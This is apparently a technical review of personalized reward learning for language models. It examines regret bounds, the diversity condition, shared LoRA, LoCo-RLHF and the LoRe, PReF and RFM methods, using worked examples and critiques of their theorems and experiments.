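The diversity condition in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* applies to candidate models whose user weight vectors are nearly correct but whose recommendations would still give users an average regret of at least some fixed ε₀. Let λᵢ be user i's true weight vector, and let g be the difference between a candidate's shared features and the true ones for a given prompt and response. The condition requires the average of (λᵢ·g)² over users, prompts and responses to stay above some positive number, however close the candidate's weight vectors get to the true ones.

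The product λᵢ·g is the change in user i's reward when the features change. So the condition requires that any feature change large enough to spoil the recommendations also noticeably changes some users' rewards. Park and colleagues assume that the weight vectors span every feature direction. That assumption guarantees the condition if it holds in every candidate model.

The proof of bounded regret then has five steps.

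1. Models with similar rewards recommend the same responses, so the compact set contains only finitely many distinct ways of recommending. The average loss is therefore either zero or at least some positive amount, and the proof uses this amount as ε₀.
2. A model with a loss of at least ε₀ also predicts choices worse than the true model does. When the responses come from the reference policy, its average log-probability is lower by at least some γ₀ > 0. The paper uses diversity here.
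3. During online learning the responses come from the current policies instead. With K responses per question, the difference in fit is still at least γ = e^(−2ηBK)·γ₀.
4. Maximum likelihood can choose a bad model only if random variation in the choices hides a difference of this size. At round t the probability of that is at most 2N·e^(−ct), where c = γ² / (128(log K + 2B)²) and N is the number of models needed to approximate the whole set to within γ/32.
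5. Adding up the rounds shows that the total expected regret is at most 2B·(1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1)).

The offline theorem assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy, so it does not need the third step. After n comparisons, the expected loss is at most 4BN·e^(−cn), with γ₀ in place of γ. The paper also proves that no offline method can do better than log(1/ε) in general if the set contains two models with different recommendations.

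### How large the constants can be

Bounded regret is not necessarily small. The simplest test of the formula has one user, one prompt, two recipes and two candidate models. In one model, the first recipe is better by 1, and in the other, the second is better by 1.

| Reference policy and η | Bound on total regret | Actual expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes equally likely, η = 1 | 900,000 | Under 10 |
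| Recipes equally likely, η = 5 | 8 trillion | Under 300 |
| Second recipe in 1 of 1,000 samples, η = 1 | 15 trillion | Under 5,000 |

The offline bound is also loose. With equally likely recipes, it requires about 25,000 comparisons for an expected loss of 0.1, but about 15 would be enough.

Two features of the formula cause most of this. The first is the factor e^(−2ηBK), which is squared in c. With two responses per question, the bound therefore grows as e^(8ηB), a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷ when ηB is 5.

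The second is γ₀, which becomes tiny when a response that matters is rare under the reference policy. The paper states that the offline theorem needs no additional coverage assumption, but poor coverage still makes γ₀ small. If a language model gives each of an answer's 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a probability of 0.8, it writes that exact answer about twice in 10 billion samples. The bound grows with the inverse square of this probability. The last row of the table shows that rare responses are a real problem, unlike much of the looseness in the formula.

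The bound also grows with the number of users. Suppose one user's weights can change while everyone else's stay the same. A mistake about that user then affects the average fit only in proportion to their share of the rounds. With 1,000 equally frequent users, γ₀ is about 1,000 times smaller than with one user, and the bound is at least a million times larger. Separate systems for each user would have a combined bound only 1,000 times larger. So the theorem doesn't show that sharing features reduces regret.

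### Why diversity cannot fail under C1 and C2

The second step of the proof does not need diversity. If the diversity condition failed, there would be a sequence of pairs of candidate models whose predicted choices became more and more alike, even though following one model when the other was true always led to regret of at least ε₀.

Because the set is compact, some of these pairs would approach a limiting pair that also belongs to the set. The two limiting models would predict identical choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to more than two responses, their rewards could then differ only by a constant for each user and prompt. The models would therefore recommend the same responses, and following one instead of the other would cause no loss. But C2 ensures that the loss changes continuously from pair to pair, so the limiting loss would also be at least ε₀, which contradicts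 the loss being zero.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* contains both halves of this argument in its appendices. Lemma F.1 uses compactness to prove that bad recommendations always come with a worse fit, assuming C1 and C2 but not diversity. The offline theorem, which relies on this lemma, does not assume diversity either. Theorem E.14 proves that the link between bad recommendations and worse fit is equivalent to diversity. Together, Lemma F.1 and Theorem E.14 imply that every set of models satisfying C1 and C2 also satisfies the diversity condition.

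Kang does not draw this conclusion, but it removes the basis for claiming that diversity is necessary. The logarithmic lower bound, Theorem 4.5, assumes C1, C2 and a failure of diversity. These cannot all hold, so the theorem is vacuously true. The upper bound still holds, but its diversity assumption is redundant.

We can check this more quickly by treating each combination of user and prompt as a single prompt. The personalised problem then becomes a case of Kang's earlier theorem, which has no diversity condition. For example, if 1,000 users have identical weight vectors, those vectors do not span ten feature directions. But a system can learn the users' preferences as if one user had made all the choices, and its regret stays bounded.

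The logarithm in the lower bound is also somewhat arbitrary. The proof relies on pairs of models that become arbitrarily hard to distinguish, and uses a pair whose similarity depends on the number of rounds. With a more similar pair, the same steps would give regret proportional to the number of rounds. If such pairs existed, regret would be much worse than the theorem suggests.

Diversity still matters for a new user, such as the newcomer in the earlier example whose dislike of jokes the system could not learn. Kang's theorems cover only the regret of the fixed group that supplied the comparisons. An error that still gives everyone in this group the right recommendations adds nothing to that regret, so the theorems don't capture the main reason for wanting diverse users.

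### Simulations with ten users

The experiments in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* use artificial data, in which each prompt and response is a vector of five numbers instead of text. Each reward is a weighted sum of ten latent features. There are ten users, each with 100 prompts and 100 possible responses, and the best response's reward is always at least 1.0 higher than the next best. Kang ran the online algorithm once at each of three values of η, for 400,000 rounds per run.

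| η | Regret after 200,000 rounds | Regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Nearly all the regret came from the first half of each run, as the theory predicts. But even in the best run, the last mistake came after about 10,000 comparisons per user. A user who answers a few dozen questions would stop before the initial learning phase ended.

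These runs cannot test the contrast between diverse and uniform users, because Kang did not simulate a group without diversity. The size of the regret would not establish the contrast either, because with the gap in this simulation, the logarithmic lower bound would be less than 2 units of regret over 400,000 rounds, while the diverse group accumulated about 40,000.

The online simulation also doesn't test whether sharing features across users helps. Each user's reward depends on a 5 × 5 table of numbers. With ten users and ten latent features, each feature could be one user's table, and each user could put all their weight on their own. Sharing therefore doesn't restrict the rewards, and the simulation amounts to ten separate problems with 25 unknowns each.

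The system also departed from the theory in two smaller ways. It drew one response from its current policy and the other uniformly at random, whereas in the theorem both come from the current policy. Its fitting procedure was an approximate search that was not guaranteed to find the exact maximum.

Kang ran an offline simulation with groups of 10, 50 and 100 users and up to 100,000 comparisons per group. The average loss fell roughly exponentially in all three groups. The shared features restricted the rewards in the two larger groups, but Kang did not compare the joint fit with separate fits.

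To check diversity in the online simulation, Kang multiplied the covariance matrix of the users' weights by a matrix of feature differences between the best and second-best responses, taken from the 10% of cases with the smallest gaps. The trace of the product (the sum of its diagonal entries) was 17.46. A positive trace shows that users differ along at least one relevant direction, but not necessarily along every one. If two features matter and users differ only on the first, the trace can still be positive.

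In this simulation the covariance matrix must miss a direction, because subtracting the average weight vector from each user's leaves ten vectors that add up to zero, and these can span at most nine directions. An appendix contains a better test, which omits the subtraction and measures the users' mean squared weight in the direction where it is smallest. The result is 3.05, so the true weight vectors span all ten directions.

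The size of the diagnostic means little by itself because it also depends on the scale of the users' weights. For the same ten simulated users, it falls from 17.46 to 0.70 in the offline simulation, where the weights are one-fifth as large.

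## Low-rank reward parameters: shared LoRA and LoCo-RLHF

In the simplest model of Park and colleagues, each shared feature is a weighted sum of raw features. The table of users' weights on the raw features, with one row per user, has low rank, which means that every row is a mixture of a few patterns. The table below has rank 2 because two patterns are enough to make all four rows.

| Cook | Mixture | Detail | Warnings | Jokes | Stories |
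|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Playful | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Careful + playful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Careful − playful | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Once we know the patterns, part of a row determines the rest. If a new cook has weights of 2 on warnings and −4 on jokes, their row must be the careful pattern minus twice the playful one, so their weights on detail and stories are −1 and −3.

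Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) applies the same idea to a neural network's weights. Engineers freeze a large weight matrix and train a low-rank change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but the two thin matrices for a rank-32 change have only 262,144 in total.

### LoRA with a factor that all users share

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, give each user a reward function with its own d₁ × d₂ parameter matrix,

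Θᵢ = Θ₀ + B·Wᵢ.

Here Θ₀ is the starting matrix, B is a d₁ × k matrix that all users share, and Wᵢ is a k × d₂ matrix for user i. The users' changes, placed side by side, form the matrix B·[W₁, …, W_N], whose rank is at most k.

When d₂ = 1 and the reward is linear, Wᵢ is a list of k weights, and the model reduces to linear shared features. A larger d₂ makes the model more flexible. Wᵢ extracts k numbers from the input to a network layer, and B then turns those numbers into changes in the layer's output. Two users' networks can therefore respond to different things in the same recipe, as long as the changes stay within the same k output directions.

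This flexibility requires many more parameters. The table assumes 1,000 users, k = 32 and d₁ = d₂ = 4,096, except in the last row, where d₂ = 1.

| Method | Numbers to fit, per user |
|---|---|
| Train the whole matrix for each user | 16.8 million |
| Separate LoRA for each user | 262,144 |
| LoRA with shared B | 131,203 |
| Linear shared features | 163 |

For a square matrix, sharing B reduces the number of parameters by at most half compared with separate LoRA, no matter how many users there are, because each user still needs their own Wᵢ.

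The algorithm follows the same three steps as that of Park and colleagues, except that the joint fit finds B and the personal matrices instead of features and weight vectors. Theorem 4.2 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, user i loses at most a constant times

√( log(𝒩/δ) / (νNn) + (k·d₂ + log(N/δ)) / n + √b̄ / ν + bᵢ ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N, n | The number of users and the number of comparisons from each |
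| 𝒩 | The size of the family of reward functions; log 𝒩 is roughly k(d₁ + N·d₂), up to a logarithmic factor |
| bᵢ, b̄ | The squared distance between user i's true change and the best rank-k approximation, and its average over users |
| ν | The k-th largest squared singular value of the users' true changes, divided by N, which measures the weakest of the k main directions |

The first two terms are the pooled and personal terms from Park and colleagues' theorem, with k·d₂ personal parameters in place of k. In the example above, k·d₂ is 131,072. With the 5,373 comparisons per user in the experiments and all constants set to 1, the personal term alone is 4.9, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 2.

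Liu and colleagues summarise the result as a sample complexity proportional to 1/ε for a loss of ε, but the square root in the theorem implies 1/ε², as in Park and colleagues' result.

### What replaces the shared representation

According to the paper's abstract, the method works "without relying on restrictive assumptions about shared representations". This is partly right. Park and colleagues require every user's reward to be an exact weighted sum of the same features. This method allows users to depart from the common structure, but larger departures loosen the bound through bᵢ and b̄.

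The misfit term in the bound can be large, and more comparisons do not reduce it. With ν = 1 and an average misfit of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.32 even with unlimited data. Most of the misfit can also come from one person. Suppose a fifth cook has weights of 1, 0, −1 and 1 on the four features, which neither pattern can even partly explain. The best rank-2 approximation gives this cook a weight of zero on every feature, so the cook's misfit bᵢ is 3. If another 995 cooks fit the two patterns and use both about as much as the first four do, the average misfit is only 0.003, but the fifth cook's is still 3.

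The theorem also requires diversity among users, which ν measures. For the first four cooks and k = 2, ν is 4.5. If all four had the same weights as Cook 1, ν would be zero and the bound would be infinite. When each user has a single column of parameters, a large ν requires users to differ, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that users are similar.

The listed assumptions are familiar: realisability, rewards that change smoothly with the parameters, and uniform concentrability. Uniform concentrability is even more demanding here than with linear shared features. When the reward is linear in a full d₁ × d₂ matrix, this assumption requires at least d₁d₂ comparisons per user.

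The proof also needs an assumption the paper does not list, identifiability, which means that the predicted choices determine the parameters. The paper cites the mean value theorem to conclude that if the error in predicted choices is small, the fitted parameters must be close to the true ones. But the theorem supports only the claim that close parameters give similar predictions. Identifiability can fail here, as it does for ReLU networks. An attention layer multiplies "query" values by "key" values, so doubling some of the query weights and halving the matching key weights changes no reward. The experiments apply LoRA to these two kinds of weights, and a low-rank update can rescale them in this way.

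The pessimism is also weaker. Liu and colleagues define the set of plausible parameters by plain distance from the fit, whereas Zhu and colleagues allow more uncertainty in rarely compared directions. For the beginner who has compared only recipes A and B, the set must have a radius of 4 to include the true weight on jokes. The algorithm then treats the well-tested weight on detail as equally uncertain, and chooses recipe B instead of A. Coverage still affects the loss, but the theorem's "constant" includes the coverage coefficient, so this constant can differ greatly between users.

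### Five annotators again

Liu and colleagues ran experiments on the same Reddit summaries as Park and colleagues, with five annotators chosen in the same way. They added rank-32 changes to two language models and measured how often the resulting reward models predicted held-out choices. On Llama 3 8B, the best shared version reached 74.65%, against 73.25% for what they describe as the state of the art. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. With 6,190 validation comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the difference on GPT-J could easily be chance.

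They also compared sharing B with sharing the factor applied to the layer's input. Earlier work on LoRA had found that the input factors were more alike across tasks, which suggests sharing those. But here, sharing B gave higher accuracy for all five annotators and both models.

The theorem assumes the exact maximum of the likelihood, so it does not cover the training in these experiments, which ran AdamW, a standard gradient method, for three passes through the data. One version started from scratch, another spent the first two passes training a LoRA change shared by everyone, and a third did so for only 0.3 of a pass. All three had the same objective, so their accuracies should have matched if training had reached a unique best fit, but the long shared phase worked best on GPT-J and the short one on Llama 3. The researchers did not report the quality of the responses users would receive.

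### Predicting preferences from attributes

Shared LoRA learns about a user only from that user's choices. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use what a system already knows about the person, such as age or education. Their framework, LoCo-RLHF, sets the reward to

r = xᵀ·Θ·φ,

where x is a list of d_x user attributes, φ is the usual vector of d_φ response features, and Θ is an unknown matrix. Each entry of Θ records how one attribute changes the value of one feature. An entry of −1 for years of cooking experience and detail, for example, means that each extra year lowers a cook's weight on detail by 1. Multiplying the attributes by Θ gives the user's whole weight vector.

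With 20 attributes and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920 entries. Lee and colleagues assume that Θ has low rank r, so that a few combinations of attributes affect a few combinations of features. At rank 3, this leaves 12,339 free parameters.

Their policy, "pessimism in reduced subspace", takes five steps.

1. Use part of the comparisons to fit Θ. The algorithm writes Θ as a product of two thin matrices and improves them alternately by gradient descent.
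2. Find the r combinations of attributes and the r combinations of features that matter most in the fitted matrix, and rotate the coordinates so that these come first.
3. Drop the block of the rotated matrix that links the remaining attribute directions to the remaining feature directions.
4. Refit all the other entries on the rest of the comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression.
5. Choose a policy pessimistically around the new fit, as Zhu and colleagues do.

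The third step is safe because the dropped block is a product of two errors. Suppose the true patterns have size 1 and the estimated directions are off by about 0.1 on each side. The algorithm keeps the entries that link an important direction to an unimportant one, which are around 0.1, and drops those that link two unimportant directions, which are only around 0.01.

Theorem 2 bounds the suboptimality by a constant times

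C* · √( ((d_x + d_φ)·r + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where C* is the coverage coefficient in the reduced space and n now counts the comparisons from all users together. Without the low-rank assumption, d_x·d_φ would replace (d_x + d_φ)·r. In the example with 20 attributes, the low-rank bound needs about one-seventh as many comparisons. The saving can't be much larger than d_x/r, so a system that knows only a few attributes gains little from low rank.

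The theorem requires the comparisons to vary in every combination of an attribute direction and a feature direction. This holds if attributes and features are independent and each vary in every direction. It could fail if only experienced cooks compared advanced recipes. The error bound for the first step is also infinite when that step has fewer than d_x·d_φ comparisons, so the theorem gives the low-rank rate only once there is enough data to fit the full matrix. But these comparisons can be pooled across all users. In the example, about 3,300 users with 50 comparisons each would reach the threshold if half the data goes to the first step.

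### How much of the algorithm the theorem covers

LoCo-RLHF comes closer than shared LoRA to a guarantee for the training that researchers run in practice. Theorem 1 shows that the alternating gradient descent in step 1 ends near the true matrix if it starts close enough and uses a suitable step size. Lee and colleagues start from an unrestricted fit of Θ, which should be close to the true matrix when there are many comparisons, but nobody can check whether it is close enough without knowing that matrix.

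The experiments also depart from the theory. The theorem requires separate data for finding the directions and refitting the entries, but the researchers used all the data for both because this worked better in their tests. They applied the uncertainty penalty to each user and prompt separately, instead of to the policy's average. A looser bound covers this second change. The policy picks from a short list of responses, so the guarantee does not extend to training a language model.

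In the main simulations, artificial users with 20 attributes made between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons in total, choosing among ten possible responses with 29 features. The reduced matrix had 138 free parameters instead of 580. Lee and colleagues compared their method with an unrestricted greedy policy and with the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues. Their method had the lowest loss at every rank they tried, and its loss was close to zero at rank 1. Its advantage grew as the data became more concentrated on a single pair of responses, and shrank as the rank rose.

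A second test used PersonalLLM, a public benchmark with over 10,000 prompts and eight language-model responses to each. The features of each response were its scores from ten existing reward models. The users were again artificial, and Lee and colleagues drew their attributes at random, following the procedure of LoRe, a practical low-rank method. They then built a low-rank Θ and simulated the choices from the Bradley-Terry model. Their method again had the lowest loss, and it stayed stable when they added irrelevant features. Since the attributes determined the preferences by construction, neither test measures how well real attributes predict what people want.

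### New users, and people who look the same on paper

Shared LoRA needs comparisons from a new user to learn their reward function. Liu and colleagues do not include a procedure for new users, but the natural one would keep B fixed and fit a new Wᵢ. In the earlier example, Wᵢ has 131,072 entries, far too many for 50 comparisons to determine.

LoCo-RLHF needs only a new user's attributes, so it can choose a response before the user has compared anything. Its bound has no personal term because the method assumes that, once the attributes are known, there is nothing more to learn about the user. The guarantee is also an average over users and prompts, whereas Theorem 4.2 of Liu and colleagues applies to each user.

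LoCo-RLHF always predicts the same rewards for two people with the same attributes. Suppose that among beginners of the same age and education, 70% value a joke at 2 and 30% value it at −2. If two recipes differ only in the joke, a random member of this group picks the one with the joke 65% of the time. The method in effect pools the group's choices as if they were anonymous, so the fitted value of a joke is about 0.63, and the system gives jokes to everyone in the group. The 30% lose 2 units of reward each time, and their own comparisons cannot fix this because the model has no parameters specific to a person. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because no reward function in the fitted family matches the true rewards. Lee and colleagues leave robustness to such errors for future work.

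Shared LoRA can give these beginners different rewards, since each has a personal matrix. LoCo-RLHF could do the same if the attributes included a separate indicator for every user. Lee and colleagues point out that, with indicators alone, the model becomes the one Zhong and colleagues use for separate parties. But earlier comparisons would provide no information about a newcomer's indicator, so the system would still need that person's choices. Indicators for groups would avoid this but would not capture differences within each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) analyses the sample complexity of a related method for groups. The method fits shared and group-specific parameters but trains its policy for the worst-off group.

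## Reward factorisation in practice: LoRe, PReF and reward features

Three groups proposed practical versions of the model that Park and colleagues analyse, in which all users share a set of features and each user has their own weight vector. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared features a reward basis. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls them base reward functions and names its method PReF. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls its version the reward-feature model (RFM).

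All three methods have two stages. The system first fits the shared features φ and the training users' weight vectors together, using comparisons labelled with who made them. For each comparison by user i, the loss is

−log σ(wᵢ·(φ(chosen response) − φ(rejected response))).

When a new user arrives, the system freezes φ and fits only that user's weights with the same loss.

| | LoRe | PReF | RFM |
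|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss | Average for each user, added up over users | Sum over comparisons, plus a penalty on the users' weights | Average over comparisons |
| Limits on a user's weights | Non-negative, with a sum of 1 | None, but the penalty grows with their squared length | None |
| Source of the features | A linear map from 4,096 frozen numbers | Qwen 2.5 0.5B with a new final layer | Gemma 1.1 2B, trained further |
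| Number of features | Between 2 and 50, by cross-validation | 6 or 8 | 32 in the main comparisons |
| Theory in the paper | No theorem, including in the appendices | A confidence set for a new user's weights | A bound on the error in predicted choices |

Park and colleagues' theorem comes closest to covering these methods, but it assumes that the joint fit is exact and the number of features is known, and neither is true here.

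### From recommender systems to language models

LoRe adapts collaborative ranking, a technique from recommender systems. For example, a table of rewards with a row for each of 1,000 cooks and a column for each of 500 recipes has 500,000 entries. If the table has rank 5, then five weights for each cook and five feature values for each recipe determine every entry, for a total of 7,500 numbers. Once LoRe has learned the feature values from other cooks' choices, it can use a few comparisons from a new cook to predict how that cook would rank all 500 recipes.

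A language model has no such list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 9,000 digits. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the columns with a function that computes the feature values from the text. In their experiments, an existing reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns a linear map from these to the shared features. LoRe can then score responses that nobody has compared, but the information in those 4,096 numbers limits how accurate the scores can be.

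### What the limits on the weights do

LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. If one feature rewards long recipes, a cook who wants short ones needs another feature that rewards brevity. Suppose these two features are 3 times length and −3 times length. Weights of (1, 0) give a reward of 3 per unit of length, (0.5, 0.5) give 0, which means the cook is indifferent to length, and (0, 1) give −3. LoRe can represent any reward per unit from −3 to 3, but not a cook whose true reward per unit is 5.

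This limit helps when a user has given only a few answers. If a cook has always picked the longer recipe, the fitted weight on length stops at 3 instead of growing without bound. Because the weights sum to 1, any reward that all the features share counts in full for every user, so even a poor estimate of a newcomer's weights preserves the tastes that everyone shares. PReF's penalty instead pulls a newcomer's weights towards zero, where all responses get the same reward.

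Shenfeld and colleagues also use a penalty during the joint fit, partly to fix the scale of the features and weights. The penalty can't do this alone, because doubling every feature and halving every weight cuts it to a quarter without changing the rewards, so the objective can always be improved further. In practice, training stops after 500 or 1,000 steps. The penalty still seems to help, since results varied more between training runs without it.

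### A starting point for the joint fit

The joint fit is non-convex, as in the theorem of Park and colleagues, so the result can depend on where training starts. PReF chooses the starting point in four steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Enter 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second.
2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best approximation to the table with a given rank. This gives a weight vector for each user and feature differences for each pair.
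3. Train the neural network to reproduce those feature differences from the text.
4. Refine the network and the weight vectors together by penalised maximum likelihood.

The SVD treats each 0 or 1 as a noisy measurement of a choice probability, although the low-rank structure is in the log-odds. Indifference is also 0.5 in the table but 0 in the log-odds. The published algorithm does not subtract 0.5, so the largest pattern the SVD finds may partly reflect this constant rather than users' preferences. The later refinement can correct such errors, but no theorem shows it reaches the best fit.

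Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds and found that results varied much more with a random start than with an SVD start, especially for new users. But the SVD needs many users to judge the same pairs, and the original PRISM data lack this overlap. LoRe can use those data directly because its frozen text features link pairs that different people compared.

### Choosing the next question

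PReF asks a new user about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Let x be the difference between two responses' features and let p be the fitted probability of one of the choices. After several answers, the system computes

H = Σ p(1 − p)·xxᵀ + βI,

where the sum runs over the earlier questions and β sets the strength of the penalty. The uncertainty about a new pair is √(xᵀH⁻¹x) times the radius of a confidence set for the weights. Zhu and colleagues subtract a similar quantity to avoid uncertain responses, whereas PReF seeks out pairs for which it is large.

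Suppose the beginner has compared recipes A and B five times, the fitted weights are 1 for detail and 0 for jokes, and β is 0.1.

| Next pair | Difference in detail | Difference in jokes | Uncertainty, before multiplying by the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |

The system would ask about B and C, and the answer would provide its first information about jokes. In an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

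PReF can also generate new pairs of responses for the user to compare. It finds the direction in which the user's weights are most uncertain, then prompts a language model for two responses with scores at opposite ends of that direction. There is no guarantee that the language model can produce responses with the requested scores.

The theory behind this procedure treats the features as known. Lemma 4.2 gives a confidence set that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the user's true weights at every round, even though each question depends on earlier answers. The stated radius is of order e^k·k·log(t/δ) after t rounds with k features. With eight features, e^k is about 3,000.

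The proof gives a weaker result than the lemma states. Its exponential factor is e^R, and R itself grows with log(t/δ) when β is fixed. The radius therefore grows as a power of t, and that power increases with k. Since √(xᵀH⁻¹x) shrinks no faster than 1/√t, the error bound may never shrink. PReF still selects the same questions, because the radius is the same for every pair, but the lemma cannot show how many questions are enough.

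### Finding a response instead of the weights

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method that aims to find a good response instead of a good estimate of every weight. A language model generates a fixed pool of responses, the user compares pairs, and the system picks one response from the pool. This could reduce the number of questions. For example, if the pool contains only recipes without jokes, PReF might still ask about jokes because that weight is uncertain, but the answer couldn't affect which recipe in the pool is best.

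UserAlign builds on best-arm identification in logistic bandits. In a bandit problem, a system learns about several options by trying them, and best-arm identification means finding the best one in as few trials as possible. In a logistic bandit, each trial has a yes-or-no result whose probability follows the logistic function. Guarantees in this framework typically state that the algorithm returns the best option, which for UserAlign would be the best response in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ.

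Pădurean and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model, a known feature map and a known limit on the length of the user's weight vector. They define two constants of the kind usually found in such guarantees. One grows when some choices are nearly certain, as in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues. The other is the smallest difference in reward between two responses in the pool.

Identifying the better of two responses takes more comparisons when their rewards are close. If the rewards differ by 1, asking the user to compare the responses about 11 times identifies the better one with 95% probability. If they differ by 0.1, it takes about 1,100 comparisons. A method that needs only a few answers must therefore rely on large differences in reward, on users who are more consistent than the Bradley-Terry model implies, or on accepting a response that is nearly the best.

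A guarantee about the returned response would be closer to what a user cares about than a confidence set for the weights. It would still not cover errors in the feature map or the quality of the pool. If every recipe in the pool is long, even a perfect algorithm will give a long recipe to a cook who wants a short one.

### Are ten answers enough?

PReF's figure of about ten comparisons comes mainly from simulated users. In the Attributes dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each of whom preferred two traits, such as conciseness and formality. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted weights for new users and had a language model judge the personalised responses against ordinary ones. The personalised responses won 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20, so most of the benefit came from the first ten comparisons.

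Ten is plausible for this population because it contains few types of user. Seven perfectly informative yes-or-no answers could distinguish 128 users, more than the 84 in the dataset. Real people can differ in many more ways than these users do.

A second test used profiles of real PRISM participants, but GPT-4o again made the choices. The win rate was 76.7% after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10. Using the instructions that participants wrote for their own chatbots instead gave a win rate of 61.9%.

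Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF in a small study with real people. The main text reports 28 volunteers, while an appendix shows results for 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT. Each volunteer first answered 15 questions that PReF chose to learn their weights. In the next 15, they compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with a revised version that PReF had selected for them. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

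This is encouraging because the features came entirely from simulated users. But the personalised response was always a revision of the ordinary one, so some of the advantage could come from the revision itself. A comparison with revisions chosen for a different volunteer would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of revision. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised response, while others were close to indifferent.

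Barreto and colleagues tested a more varied population. They measured 13 properties of each response in UltraFeedback, such as its length and its share of adverbs, and simulated users who either liked or disliked each property. This gives 8,192 possible types of user, more than ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish. RFM learned its own features from the choices of 60 training users. The table shows how often it correctly predicted the choices of 500 new users.

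| Answers from each new user | RFM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward model for all users scored 62.6%, so with five answers or fewer, personalisation made predictions worse. RFM has 32 weights per user and no penalty or other explicit limit on them, so five answers leave at least 27 directions in the weight space undetermined. A sensible system would start from the general model and move towards a personal one as answers arrive.

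These simulated users also never made mistakes. With choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the system would probably need more answers.

The experiment supports learning the features from labelled users. When Barreto and colleagues took the general model and fitted only its last layer to each new user, accuracy with ten answers was 62.9%, hardly better than with no personalisation. They also tested a version of Park and colleagues' method, which scored 55.4% at best with ten answers. That version trained part of the feature network along with the new users' weights, whereas Park and colleagues keep the features fixed for new users, so the result does not test their procedure.

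### LoRe's results for new users

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward model and with two other personalisation methods, VPL and PAL. VPL infers a numerical code for each user from their choices, and PAL scores responses by their distance from the user's ideal point. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | New users | Answers from each | Single model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
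|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM test suits LoRe unusually well. Each artificial user's reward is a weighted average of ten reward models' scores, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The pairs are also easy because each contains the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight.

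The other two datasets contain real people's choices. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe beat the single model by 2.4 percentage points when each of the 20 training users supplied 150 comparisons. On PRISM the gain was much larger, at ten points from only about four answers per person. This is hard to reconcile with RFM's poor results after five answers, although LoRe's constraint may explain part of the difference by preserving common tastes. The independent tests discussed later are a better basis for judging how large the benefit usually is.

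### What the bound of Barreto and colleagues covers

Barreto and colleagues consider m raters, drawn at random from a population, who each make n comparisons. Their loss is minus the log-probability of the actual choice, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed predictor of choices, Proposition 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in the data differs from the average loss in the population by at most

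(1/(3m)) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm·(V₁/n + V₂) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

V₁ is the variance of the loss within one user's comparisons, averaged over users, and V₂ is the variance between users' average losses. More comparisons per rater reduce the effect of V₁ but not of V₂. The table shows 60,000 comparisons divided among different numbers of raters, assuming V₁ = 0.01, V₂ = 0.0025 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
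|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 0.0023 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 0.0013 |

For scale, if the loss is capped at 5 before rescaling, predicting 50% every time gives a rescaled loss of 0.14. With 60 raters, the bound would still be about 0.047 even with unlimited comparisons from each, because 60 people may not represent the population. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of raters, m, grows.

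A system cannot learn someone's weights from one answer, although the formula suggests collecting one comparison from each of many people. To cover new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the predictor. Before each prediction about a person, the system draws a fixed number of that person's other comparisons and fits their weights. If it draws 30, each rater must supply 31 comparisons where the formula counts one. The bound applies only if the system also trains this way, but the experiments used the ordinary joint fit.

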